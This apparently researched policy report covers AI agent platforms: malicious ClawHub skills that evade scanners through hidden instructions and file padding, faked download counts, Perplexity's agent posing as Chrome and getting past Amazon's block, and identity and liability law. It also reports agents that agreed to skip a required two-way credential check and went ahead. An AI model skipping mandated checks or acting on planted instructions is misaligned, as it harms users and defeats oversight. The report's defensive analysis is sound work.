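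McCarty contacted OpenClaw several times. Its founder, Peter Steinberger, replied that he had too much to do to address the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. The response changed within days, after the findings became public.

### The checks ClawHub added

ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal also uses a language model to summarise what each skill's instructions and scripts do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model rates benign, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily and shows the results on each skill's page. OpenClaw admitted that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match a virus signature.

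The scans also did not protect the store's rankings from manipulation. ClawHub ranked skills with more downloads higher in its search results. In March the security company Silverfort found a function that let anyone raise a skill's download count without logging in. Its researchers published a calendar and email skill that secretly sent them the user's name and network domain, then added more than 20,000 false downloads. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the skill reached first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs because of its high score. ClawHub fixed the fault within 24 hours of the report.

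Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the store between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same fake requirement as the January campaign, and one of these had received a "Pass". A third hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The other two contained no ordinary malware, but one steered users to financial products that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool their money to push up the price of a cryptocurrency.

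OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Koi, Silverfort and Palo Alto Networks promote security products, so they have an interest in publicising threats, but OpenClaw's response suggests it accepted the findings.

ClawHub, the store, made the fullest disclosure. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) includes the verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May and the results of three scanners. ClawHub's automated review rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

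The three scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. At least one flagged 35,600 skills, but for 81.9% of these the other two raised no warning. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged only 14 of them but three quarters of the suspicious ones. A platform that published only "scanned" or "safe" would hide these differences.

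The 0.3% is not directly comparable with Koi's 12%, because by May the store was more than 20 times larger and had removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns. An OpenAI model produced nearly all the verdicts, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth. Some of the researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation and others for NVIDIA, whose scanner was one of the three. But they released the data, so other people can test their conclusions. The data include a "suspicious" verdict on a skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which is some evidence that insiders don't get special treatment.

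ClawHub is less open about its other decisions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that the owner of a hidden skill may see a diagnosis, and that banned users can appeal through a form. It sets no deadline for appeals and mentions no outside reviewer. ClawHub's *Security* says that the store doesn't publish faults in its own service unless there is evidence that they affected users or users need to act. This rule is reasonable if the store keeps good logs, but a store with poor logs could miss harm to its users. It would be safer to publish every serious fault after fixing it, with the dates when it was open and whether the logs can rule out an attack.

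### What agent developers disclose

The AI Agent Index covers the companies that make agents rather than the platforms where agents meet. The latest edition on its website, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), describes 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they were on 31 December 2025. All 30 could do general tasks with little supervision, and each was widely used or came from a major company. Twelve work mainly through chat, five work mainly through a browser or device, and thirteen are tools for building business agents.

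The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The missing share was highest for business agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat agents, at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

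| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A stable User-Agent name and published network addresses | 7 |
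| A User-Agent name resembling that of Chrome | 6 |
| Signed web requests | 1 |

The last row has changed since then, because Google and Meta now sign some of their agents' requests. The safety figures may also be out of date.

The index has other limits. The researchers searched for documents in English and Mandarin and didn't test the agents, so a blank may mean that a company keeps its safety work private. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Whether the safety work is private or was never done, a relying party is in much the same position, because it can't take account of tests it doesn't know about. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent as a whole for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

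### Logs and monitoring

An early proposal for collecting this kind of information came from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They wanted governments and the public to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assessed three ways to find out:

- *Agent identifiers* show whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one.
- *Real-time monitoring* analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can step in.
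- *Activity logs* record what went into and came out of an agent, for later investigation.

Logs are most useful for harms that develop slowly. In one example, a company has an agent find, interview and hire staff over several years. If the agent is biased, each decision may look fine on its own, and the bias may become visible only when someone compares many companies' records.

Chan and colleagues also considered who could keep these records. The company that runs an agent can generally see everything it does, while a flight-booking site sees only the requests it receives. If people run agents themselves, the cloud companies that rent them computers might help. But detailed logs reduce users' privacy and give more power to whoever holds them, so Chan and colleagues called for further study rather than immediate adoption.

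Of the three measures, companies have since made the most visible progress on identifiers, with signed web requests and separate identities for individual agents. Logs and monitoring have developed mainly for operators and their customers. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents showed a detailed trace of their actions, while twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached their limit. ClawHub's daily scans monitor skills rather than agents, and Koc and colleagues note that none of the three scanners fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill. Outsiders still have few records of how agents behave across many companies.

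### What EU law already requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, and several of its duties could serve as a model.

Its rules on the *traceability of traders* require a marketplace to collect a business's name, address, contact details, identity document, payment account and any trade registration before letting it sell to consumers. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check this information, for example against official databases, and must suspend a trader who fails to correct errors in it. Buyers can see the trader's name, contact details and registration. If the seller of Ana's washing machine used an agent, these rules would help her find the business behind the agent.

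A platform that removes or demotes something must also give the user a *statement of reasons* that sets out the facts, the law or rule the user broke, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. Users have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't let software alone decide a complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Platforms send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

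*Transparency reports* are due at least once a year and give the numbers of complaints, removals and appeals, and the error rate of automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. They must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data.

The Act is an imperfect fit for agent platforms. It lets platforms leave bots out of their user numbers, which is sensible for a social network but would exclude almost every user of a site like Moltbook. It doesn't require platforms to report how many accounts each owner has. Its rules on traders apply to businesses that sell to consumers through the platform, so they probably don't cover a hobbyist who gives away skills on ClawHub.

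### Have transparency reports changed anything?

A report can look complete and still give readers little information. Before the DSA, Germany introduced a similar reporting duty for complaints about illegal content. In the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported complaints about more than 200,000 items, while Facebook reported 1,704. Facebook's complaint form was harder to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for leaving many complaints out of its report.

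The DSA's public database has had similar problems. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, studied 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, especially in X's data. They could find these inconsistencies because the platforms had reported the same decisions in two places.

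The evidence that enforcement changes conduct is better. In June 2025 the Commission made promises by the marketplace AliExpress legally binding, including promises to improve how it traces traders. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It also objected to X's blue tick, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without a meaningful check of who they were. An agent platform that sold verification badges this way could mislead relying parties just as badly.

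Telling users why their posts were removed may affect how they post later. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. However, moderators chose when to explain, so other differences between the users could account for some of this result.

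Outside audits that name companies have perhaps the clearest record. In 2018 a study found that face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had updated their products, and found that error rates for this group had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. Companies may improve most on the test that embarrassed them, but the comparison suggests that public criticism had an effect.

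At ClawHub, too, outsiders found the malicious skills and the ranking fault, and the store acted after they reported the problems. Outside audits and access for researchers therefore seem more valuable than another report the platform writes about itself.

### The case against publishing

To limit how much openness helps attackers, a platform can keep its scanner settings private and wait until it has fixed a fault before describing it, while still publishing its results and past incidents. If ClawHub announced the largest file its scanners would read, attackers would know exactly how much padding to add, though they can also find such limits by trial and error. Silverfort found the ranking fault by reading ClawHub's public code. A criminal could have done the same, but if the code had been private, Silverfort couldn't have read it either.

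If a platform published its detailed ranking formula, competitors could copy this trade secret and sellers could exploit it. The DSA deals with this by requiring platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations, but not the formula itself. Auditors can see more in confidence, and platforms can remove confidential details from the public version of an audit. The public then depends on auditors whom the platform chooses and pays, which is a good reason to give independent researchers access too.

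Even a small platform could publish counts of its agents, owners and removals, because software can produce them at almost no cost. Expensive audits could wait until the platform grew. The DSA exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets from most of the duties above, though they must still give reasons for removals. But staff numbers are a poor guide to the size of an agent platform. A new site can register more than a million agents within days, as Moltbook did, and Koi argues that manual review can't keep up once a store has more than 2,000 skills. It would make more sense to base the exemption on the number of agents or installations.

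*It creates false confidence.* In November 2026, a malicious skill on another store, skills.sh, had three independent security audits marked "PASS", according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Users might have been more careful if the page had shown no audits. Agents that choose their own skills may be even easier to mislead, since they can act on a label or score without anyone looking at it. A store could reduce this risk by publishing, next to each "Pass", how many skills with that label later turned out to be malicious.

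## Must an agent identify itself, and may a website refuse it?

Some laws in the EU and the US require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but no general law in either place requires Ana's agent to tell a website who runs it or whom it acts for. A website can demand this in its terms, and it can usually refuse agents altogether. It is less clear what the website can do about an agent that uses the site anyway. The leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account.

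### What Amazon demanded

The dispute started a year before the lawsuit. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's version of it. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant working in customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to make the assistant identify itself, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

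In its letter, Amazon demanded that Comet's agents identify themselves and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided about them. The second demand depends on the first, because Amazon can't reliably block an agent it can't recognise. Amazon argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that it put customers' passwords and payment details at risk. Security researchers had already shown that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection.

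In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But California had to pass a law in 2020 to stop delivery apps from taking orders for restaurants that hadn't agreed, so the comparison supports passing a new law more than it shows what existing law requires.

Perplexity argued that a user's assistant has the user's permissions, so if Ana may log in and buy a kettle, she may have software do it for her. In court the company said that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It also called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon sells those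 advertisements and Perplexity wants to use Amazon's store without negotiating for access.

### The first ruling: two permissions

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a *preliminary injunction*, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected.

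Chesney relied on a 2016 ruling about Power Ventures, a company that gathered its users' information from several social networks. The users had agreed to this, but Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Power carried on from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the users' permission was no longer enough. It compared their permission to lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box. The bank can still refuse to let the friend into the building.

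Chesney applied this reasoning to Comet. Search Engine Journal explains that the court treated the shopper's consent and Amazon's authorisation as separate requirements, so Ana could not give Comet access to the store just by sharing her password.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then paused it during the appeal. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned in its brief that the ruling would let platforms use criminal law to block competing software that their users had chosen to install.

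### The appeal: who accessed Amazon?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description, which comes to this:

1. The user tells the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
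3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.

The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with Comet's help. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing it under the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or an organisation. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The California claim failed for the same reason.

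The court also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the ruling also did not depend on whether Perplexity had Amazon's authorisation, because a company that never accessed the site did not need any.

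The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* as a win for user control and for the journalists and researchers who study platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, is less sure that users have won, because Amazon might sue them instead if they are the ones accessing its site. He also expects courts to look closely at how much the software company does, since if it does enough, it could become the one accessing the site.

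Many agents are probably closer to that point than Comet. An assistant whose browser runs on its operator's servers connects to Amazon from those servers, just as Power connected to Facebook from its own computers. Most requests from Meta's Muse come from cloud networks, so the ruling may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity.

### From hacking to contract

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

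Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions the users had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

A contract claim avoids the question of who "accessed" a computer, but Amazon has to show that the defendant agreed to its terms. Ana agreed to them when she opened her account, so Amazon could close it if she sends an agent. Whether Perplexity agreed may depend on what its own staff did on the site. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity employees "doing the tinkering" might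 be viable.

On 1 December the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If the assistant on those devices reaches Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August reasoning would not apply well. For now there is no final judgment and no injunction against Perplexity. No ruling in the case has required Amazon to let agents in, so it can keep blocking those it detects.

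### United and Delta choose differently

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced that it would block personal AI agents that lack its permission. The ban covers its website and app, as well as agents that book through travel agencies. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that travellers can still use an agent to compare fares, but that a person has to complete the purchase and the check-in. United's contract with passengers now lets it cancel an agent's booking without notice, though it will honour bookings made before the announcement.

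United gave security as its main reason. An agent with a customer's login could buy the wrong ticket or spend frequent-flyer miles. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United also argued that only a person can confirm at check-in that a bag contains no explosives. The baggage argument is a good reason to keep agents out of that step of check-in, but it doesn't explain a ban on booking. Commercial motives probably matter too. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying, "I don't want to create another middleman."

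Delta Air Lines made the opposite choice and admits agents through customers' own accounts, holding the customers responsible for what the agents do. This is close to the Ninth Circuit's view of Comet as the user's tool. Delta's policy lets Ana use whichever agent she likes, but she bears the risk if the agent books the wrong flight. US rules reduce that risk a little. For flights at least a week away, airlines must either let customers cancel for free within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment.

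How useful a verified identity is depends on the airline's policy. At United, even perfect proof that Ana authorised the booking wouldn't help unless the airline had approved her agent, and an agent that identified itself would be easier to block. At Delta, such proof would mainly help in a later dispute over whether the agent was hers.

US businesses are generally free to choose whom they deal with, so both policies are probably lawful. But a dominant company that admitted its own agents and shut out competitors' might break competition law, and a blind customer who relies on an agent to use a badly designed website might have a claim under disability law. Both arguments would be fairly new.

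Most customers may not notice either policy yet. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, according to company figures cited by Engadget. Agents ordered 500 of the deliveries and four of the rides, or fewer than two in a million in total.

### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty for agents to identify themselves. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A provider can leave it out if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

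If Ana's agent writes to a human seller in the EU, a message such as "I'm an AI assistant" would satisfy Article 50. The agent doesn't have to name its model, its operator or Ana. If it only clicks through a shop's website, or bargains with the seller's own agent, it isn't interacting directly with a person, so this duty probably doesn't apply. Article 50 would therefore not have settled Amazon's complaint about Comet.

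Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Such a mark can show that an AI wrote a message, but it needn't show whose agent sent it.

Several US states have narrower laws. The table compares some of them with Article 50 and with Singapore's guidance on agents.

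| Rule | When someone must disclose the AI | Must they name the system or its owner? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | When it interacts directly with a person, unless this is obvious | No | Yes |
| California's bot law | When someone would otherwise use a bot to deceive a person about a sale or a vote | No | Yes |
| Utah's AI law | When a consumer clearly asks a business, or at the outset in some high-risk services | No | Yes |
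| Maine's chatbot law | When a consumer might otherwise think a business's chatbot is human | No | Yes |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | When people use or deal with an organisation's agents | It recommends identities that lead back to someone responsible | No |

California's law, in force since 2019, depends on intent. A seller who sets up ten bots to pose as eager buyers and push up a price would probably break it, but someone whose shopping agent doesn't mention that it is software probably would not. Utah's and Maine's laws protect consumers from businesses, so they don't help a shop that wants to know whether its customer is an agent.

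Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks before they deploy an agent, make specific people accountable for it, use technical controls and teach users their responsibilities. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. These recommendations go well beyond Article 50 but, like NIST's tenets, are voluntary. Organisations in Singapore are still responsible for their agents under the country's ordinary laws.

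The EU's Digital Services Act may also require a marketplace to identify the business behind a seller's agent, but that duty applies whether or not the business uses an agent.

### Who answers for what an agent does?

In law, an "agent" is traditionally a person or company that acts for someone else. Software has no legal standing, so it can't be an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

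That doesn't stop software from making contracts for its users. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts between two programs even if no person reviewed the deal. In 2020, Singapore's highest court similarly upheld contracts between two trading programs that had traded at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had reversed the trades. To judge whether one side had exploited an obvious mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test is harder to apply to Ana's agent, since nobody programmed it to accept a particular price.

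Companies can't avoid liability by blaming the software either. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

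The same general rules suggest answers for Ana's purchases, though the details vary between countries.

| What happens | Who probably answers | What a verified credential adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a £380 washing machine that Ana dislikes | Ana, though UK law usually lets her return an online purchase within 14 days | Proof that she authorised it |
| The agent orders two by mistake | Ana, unless the seller knew it was a mistake | Evidence that she allowed only one |
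| A seller's hidden instructions make the agent buy a £900 television | The seller, who can't enforce a sale obtained by deception | Evidence of her £400 limit |
| Someone else's hidden instructions cause the same order from an honest seller | Ana or the seller, and perhaps the operator if it was careless | Evidence of whether the seller could see the limit |
| The agent posts lies that ruin a stranger's business | Ana, the operator or both, depending on who wrote the post or failed to take care | A link from the post to Ana and the operator |

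Without a credential, the seller might reasonably assume that an agent using Ana's account is allowed to spend £900. If the agent presents a signed £400 limit and the seller ignores it, the seller can hardly claim to have relied on Ana's authority. Accepting detailed credentials therefore gives sellers better proof of valid orders but makes it harder for them to justify accepting invalid ones.

A credential is less useful for proving negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have done. It can show that Ana's operator ran the agent, but not whether the operator tested it properly or ignored warnings about prompt injection. For that, a court would need test results, logs and the operator's internal messages.

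### Can terms of service put all the blame on the owner?

Some platforms try to settle liability in advance through their terms, as Moltbook does by making owners "solely responsible" for their agents. Such a term can affect what the owner may claim from the platform, and can require the owner to reimburse the platform if somebody else sues it. But it doesn't bind a stranger whose business the agent ruined, because the stranger never agreed to it. The stranger can still sue the platform or the operator, and a court would decide the claim under ordinary law.

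Even between the platform and the owner, a court may not enforce the term. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and unfair terms don't bind consumers. California law voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud. Children can usually cancel their contracts, which matters on a platform that lets 13-year-olds own agents.

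Lawmakers have also limited how far AI companies can avoid liability. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will cover software, and companies won't be able to exclude that liability by contract. But the EU rules cover only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help Ana if her agent overpays.

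Making the owner solely liable can also leave a victim with nothing if the owner can't pay. The operator may be able to pay, and it can often prevent the harm more cheaply because it controls the software. Delta's policy makes sense for choices customers control, such as the date of a flight, but makes less sense for security faults they can't see.

### Attaching terms to an agent's deal

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that companies can already move an agent's money and authorise its purchases, but lack a reliable record of who agreed to what, and under which country's law. The association, which runs private hearings to settle disputes outside court, launched the protocol with the company Integra Ledger on 24 June 2026, according to Cejvan (2026), in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*.

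Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* describes the simplest form of the protocol as one small file at a fixed address on a service's website. The file has one required field and points to the service's legal terms. Before buying a washing machine, Ana's agent could fetch the file and read the rules on returns. Higher levels of the protocol add stronger evidence, including proof that a party explicitly intended to agree.

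The highest level of the Legal Context Protocol, *Level 4*, adds links to arbitration, mediation or *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. The protocol also suggests software that checks whether the seller delivered what it promised before the payment goes through. This would suit small purchases, where a dispute could cost more than the goods. The protocol doesn't specify which method to use or enforce the result.

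The protocol addresses disputes, which payment schemes such as AP2 leave to others. But the basic file proves only that the seller published some terms. If the seller changes them after the sale, Ana needs evidence of the version her agent saw, such as a signed fingerprint of the text. She may also not have authorized her agent to accept unusual terms, such as a promise to pay the seller's legal costs.

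Consumer law can also override the terms. In the UK, a clause that sends a consumer's claim of up to £5,000 to arbitration is automatically unfair, so it wouldn't stop Ana from taking a dispute over a £400 washing machine to court. The protocol is probably more useful to two companies whose agents trade with each other regularly. They can negotiate the terms in advance, and their disputes are more often large enough to justify an arbitrator's fee.

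## Does verified identity make agents more trustworthy?

Verified identity could make agents more trustworthy by helping people predict how an agent will behave, deterring people from misusing agents, or speeding up redress when an agent does harm. A credential can do one of these without the others.

### Does a credential predict conduct?

An agent with a valid credential can still become a confused deputy, so a seller who wants a forecast needs evidence about behaviour.

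*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* shows roughly how much evidence that takes. It proposes a profile containing a claim that an outsider could disprove, namely that one deployment works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated types of action and under stated controls. For Ana's agent, the claim might be that it buys household goods from UK shops for up to £400 without asking her. The claim would fail if the agent then booked a holiday.

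The profile also grades the evidence for an agent's reliability. At the lowest level, a company only asserts that its agent is reliable. At the next, it tests the agent in the agent's own environment, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the same tests. An agent that fails a safety requirement gets no profile, however well it does on average. The proposal is a working draft, so nobody yet knows how well a good profile predicts an agent's conduct. An identity credential would play a small but necessary part, because the seller needs to know which deployment the profile describes.

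Even good tests leave some doubt. Engineers can prove that a simple rule-based bot will follow its specification, but Xia and colleagues point out that current proof systems can't do this for a large language model. Testers have to rely on samples instead. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its purchases. The chance that it gets through 300 test purchases without one is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

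A perfect score on 300 tests is decent evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only for purchases like those in the tests. An attacker will look for a situation the testers didn't try.

### The agents that skipped a check

A credential also protects nobody if the agents don't check it. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, tested what happens when language models run the checks themselves. They built two separate systems with two agents in each. Every agent had a decentralised identifier on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia, and a digital wallet for its credentials. The procedure went like this:

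1. A new agent shows a basic credential to the agent that issues credentials in its own system.
2. The issuing agent shows its own credentials in return.
3. If both checks succeed, the issuing agent signs a more detailed credential for the new agent.
4. The new agent uses this credential to prove its identity to an agent in the other system.

Ordinary software made and checked the signatures, but the models passed the credentials along and decided what to do next by following a written description of the steps. The team ran the first three steps 100 times per model in each system, and the last step 10 times per model. With the four OpenAI models the paper names, that makes 840 runs.

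In one of 840 runs, an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough. The issuing agent then went ahead with the credential, although their instructions required both checks. One case is too few to estimate a rate from, but if the rate were 1 in 840 (about 0.12%), a service that handles 10,000 such exchanges a day would have about 12 of these failures daily. The test also didn't include an attacker trying to talk an agent out of the check, and such attacks would probably make these failures more common.

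Many more runs failed without causing harm. Some agents forgot information they already had or waited forever for more, and others misspelled part of a credential, which invalidated its signature. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in one system but relatively few in the other, although the instructions were largely the same. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

In any case, a simple remedy is to have ordinary code carry the credentials and enforce both checks, while the model decides matters that need judgement, such as whether to share a credential with a stranger. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to redesign their system this way.

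Agents may also act on claims that nobody has verified. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents chose between businesses' agents. The researchers gave some dishonest businesses invented awards and reviews. These did not mislead Claude Sonnet 4, but two smaller open models paid the dishonest businesses more. A signed award would help such an agent only if its software ignored unsigned ones.

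### Do agents respond to reputation?

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies how agents use records of each other's conduct. In its game, one agent decides how much of its money to give to another, and the recipient gets twice that amount, so everyone does better if everyone gives. Before deciding, each agent sees how the recipient treated others in recent rounds.

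The results depended heavily on the model. Given the same type of information about each other's past conduct, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. When the researchers also let agents pay to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to improve their results. A record of past conduct therefore seems to help only if the agents that read it can use it to cooperate.

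Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*. Their agents formed opinions of each other through direct dealings and gossip, and could cut ties with agents they distrusted. Cooperation lasted longer with this system than without it, and exploitative agents ended up isolated.

In both studies, agents could not escape a bad record by coming back under a new name. The studies show what reputation can do once identity works, and are probably the best experimental case for verified identity. But both used simple games and models that are now old, and no agent had an owner who wanted it to cheat.

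Knowing who the other party is can also change an agent's behaviour in less useful ways. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game in which each player chooses how much to pay into a shared pot. Some models were told they were playing against "another AI agent", and others that they were playing against themselves. This significantly changed how much the models cooperated, although the rules were the same. An agent that reveals which model it runs on might therefore get a better or worse price for reasons unrelated to its reliability.

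### Does signing deter attackers?

A signature can lead back to its owner, so attackers may avoid signing. If they do, a missing signature becomes a warning sign, but a weak one if many honest agents don't sign either.

Suppose a marketplace has an entrance that only agents use. It receives 1,000 requests an hour, of which 100 are malicious and unsigned. If 10% of the honest agents sign, then 810 of the 900 honest requests are also unsigned, and the malicious share of unsigned requests is

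100 ÷ (100 + 810) ≈ 11%.

That is hardly more than the 10% among all requests. If 90% of the honest agents sign, only 90 honest requests are unsigned, and the share is

100 ÷ (100 + 90) ≈ 53%.

| Honest agents that sign | Unsigned honest requests | Malicious share of unsigned requests | Honest requests lost per attack if the site blocks all unsigned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 11% | 8.1 |
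| 50% | 450 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 53% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 9 | 92% | 0.09 |

Suppose also that each attack costs the marketplace £5 and each honest request it turns away costs £1. If 10% of honest agents sign, blocking all unsigned requests would cost the marketplace £810 and save it £500. If 90% sign, blocking would cost £90 and save the same amount. Blocking breaks even when about 44% of honest agents sign, which leaves 500 honest requests unsigned.

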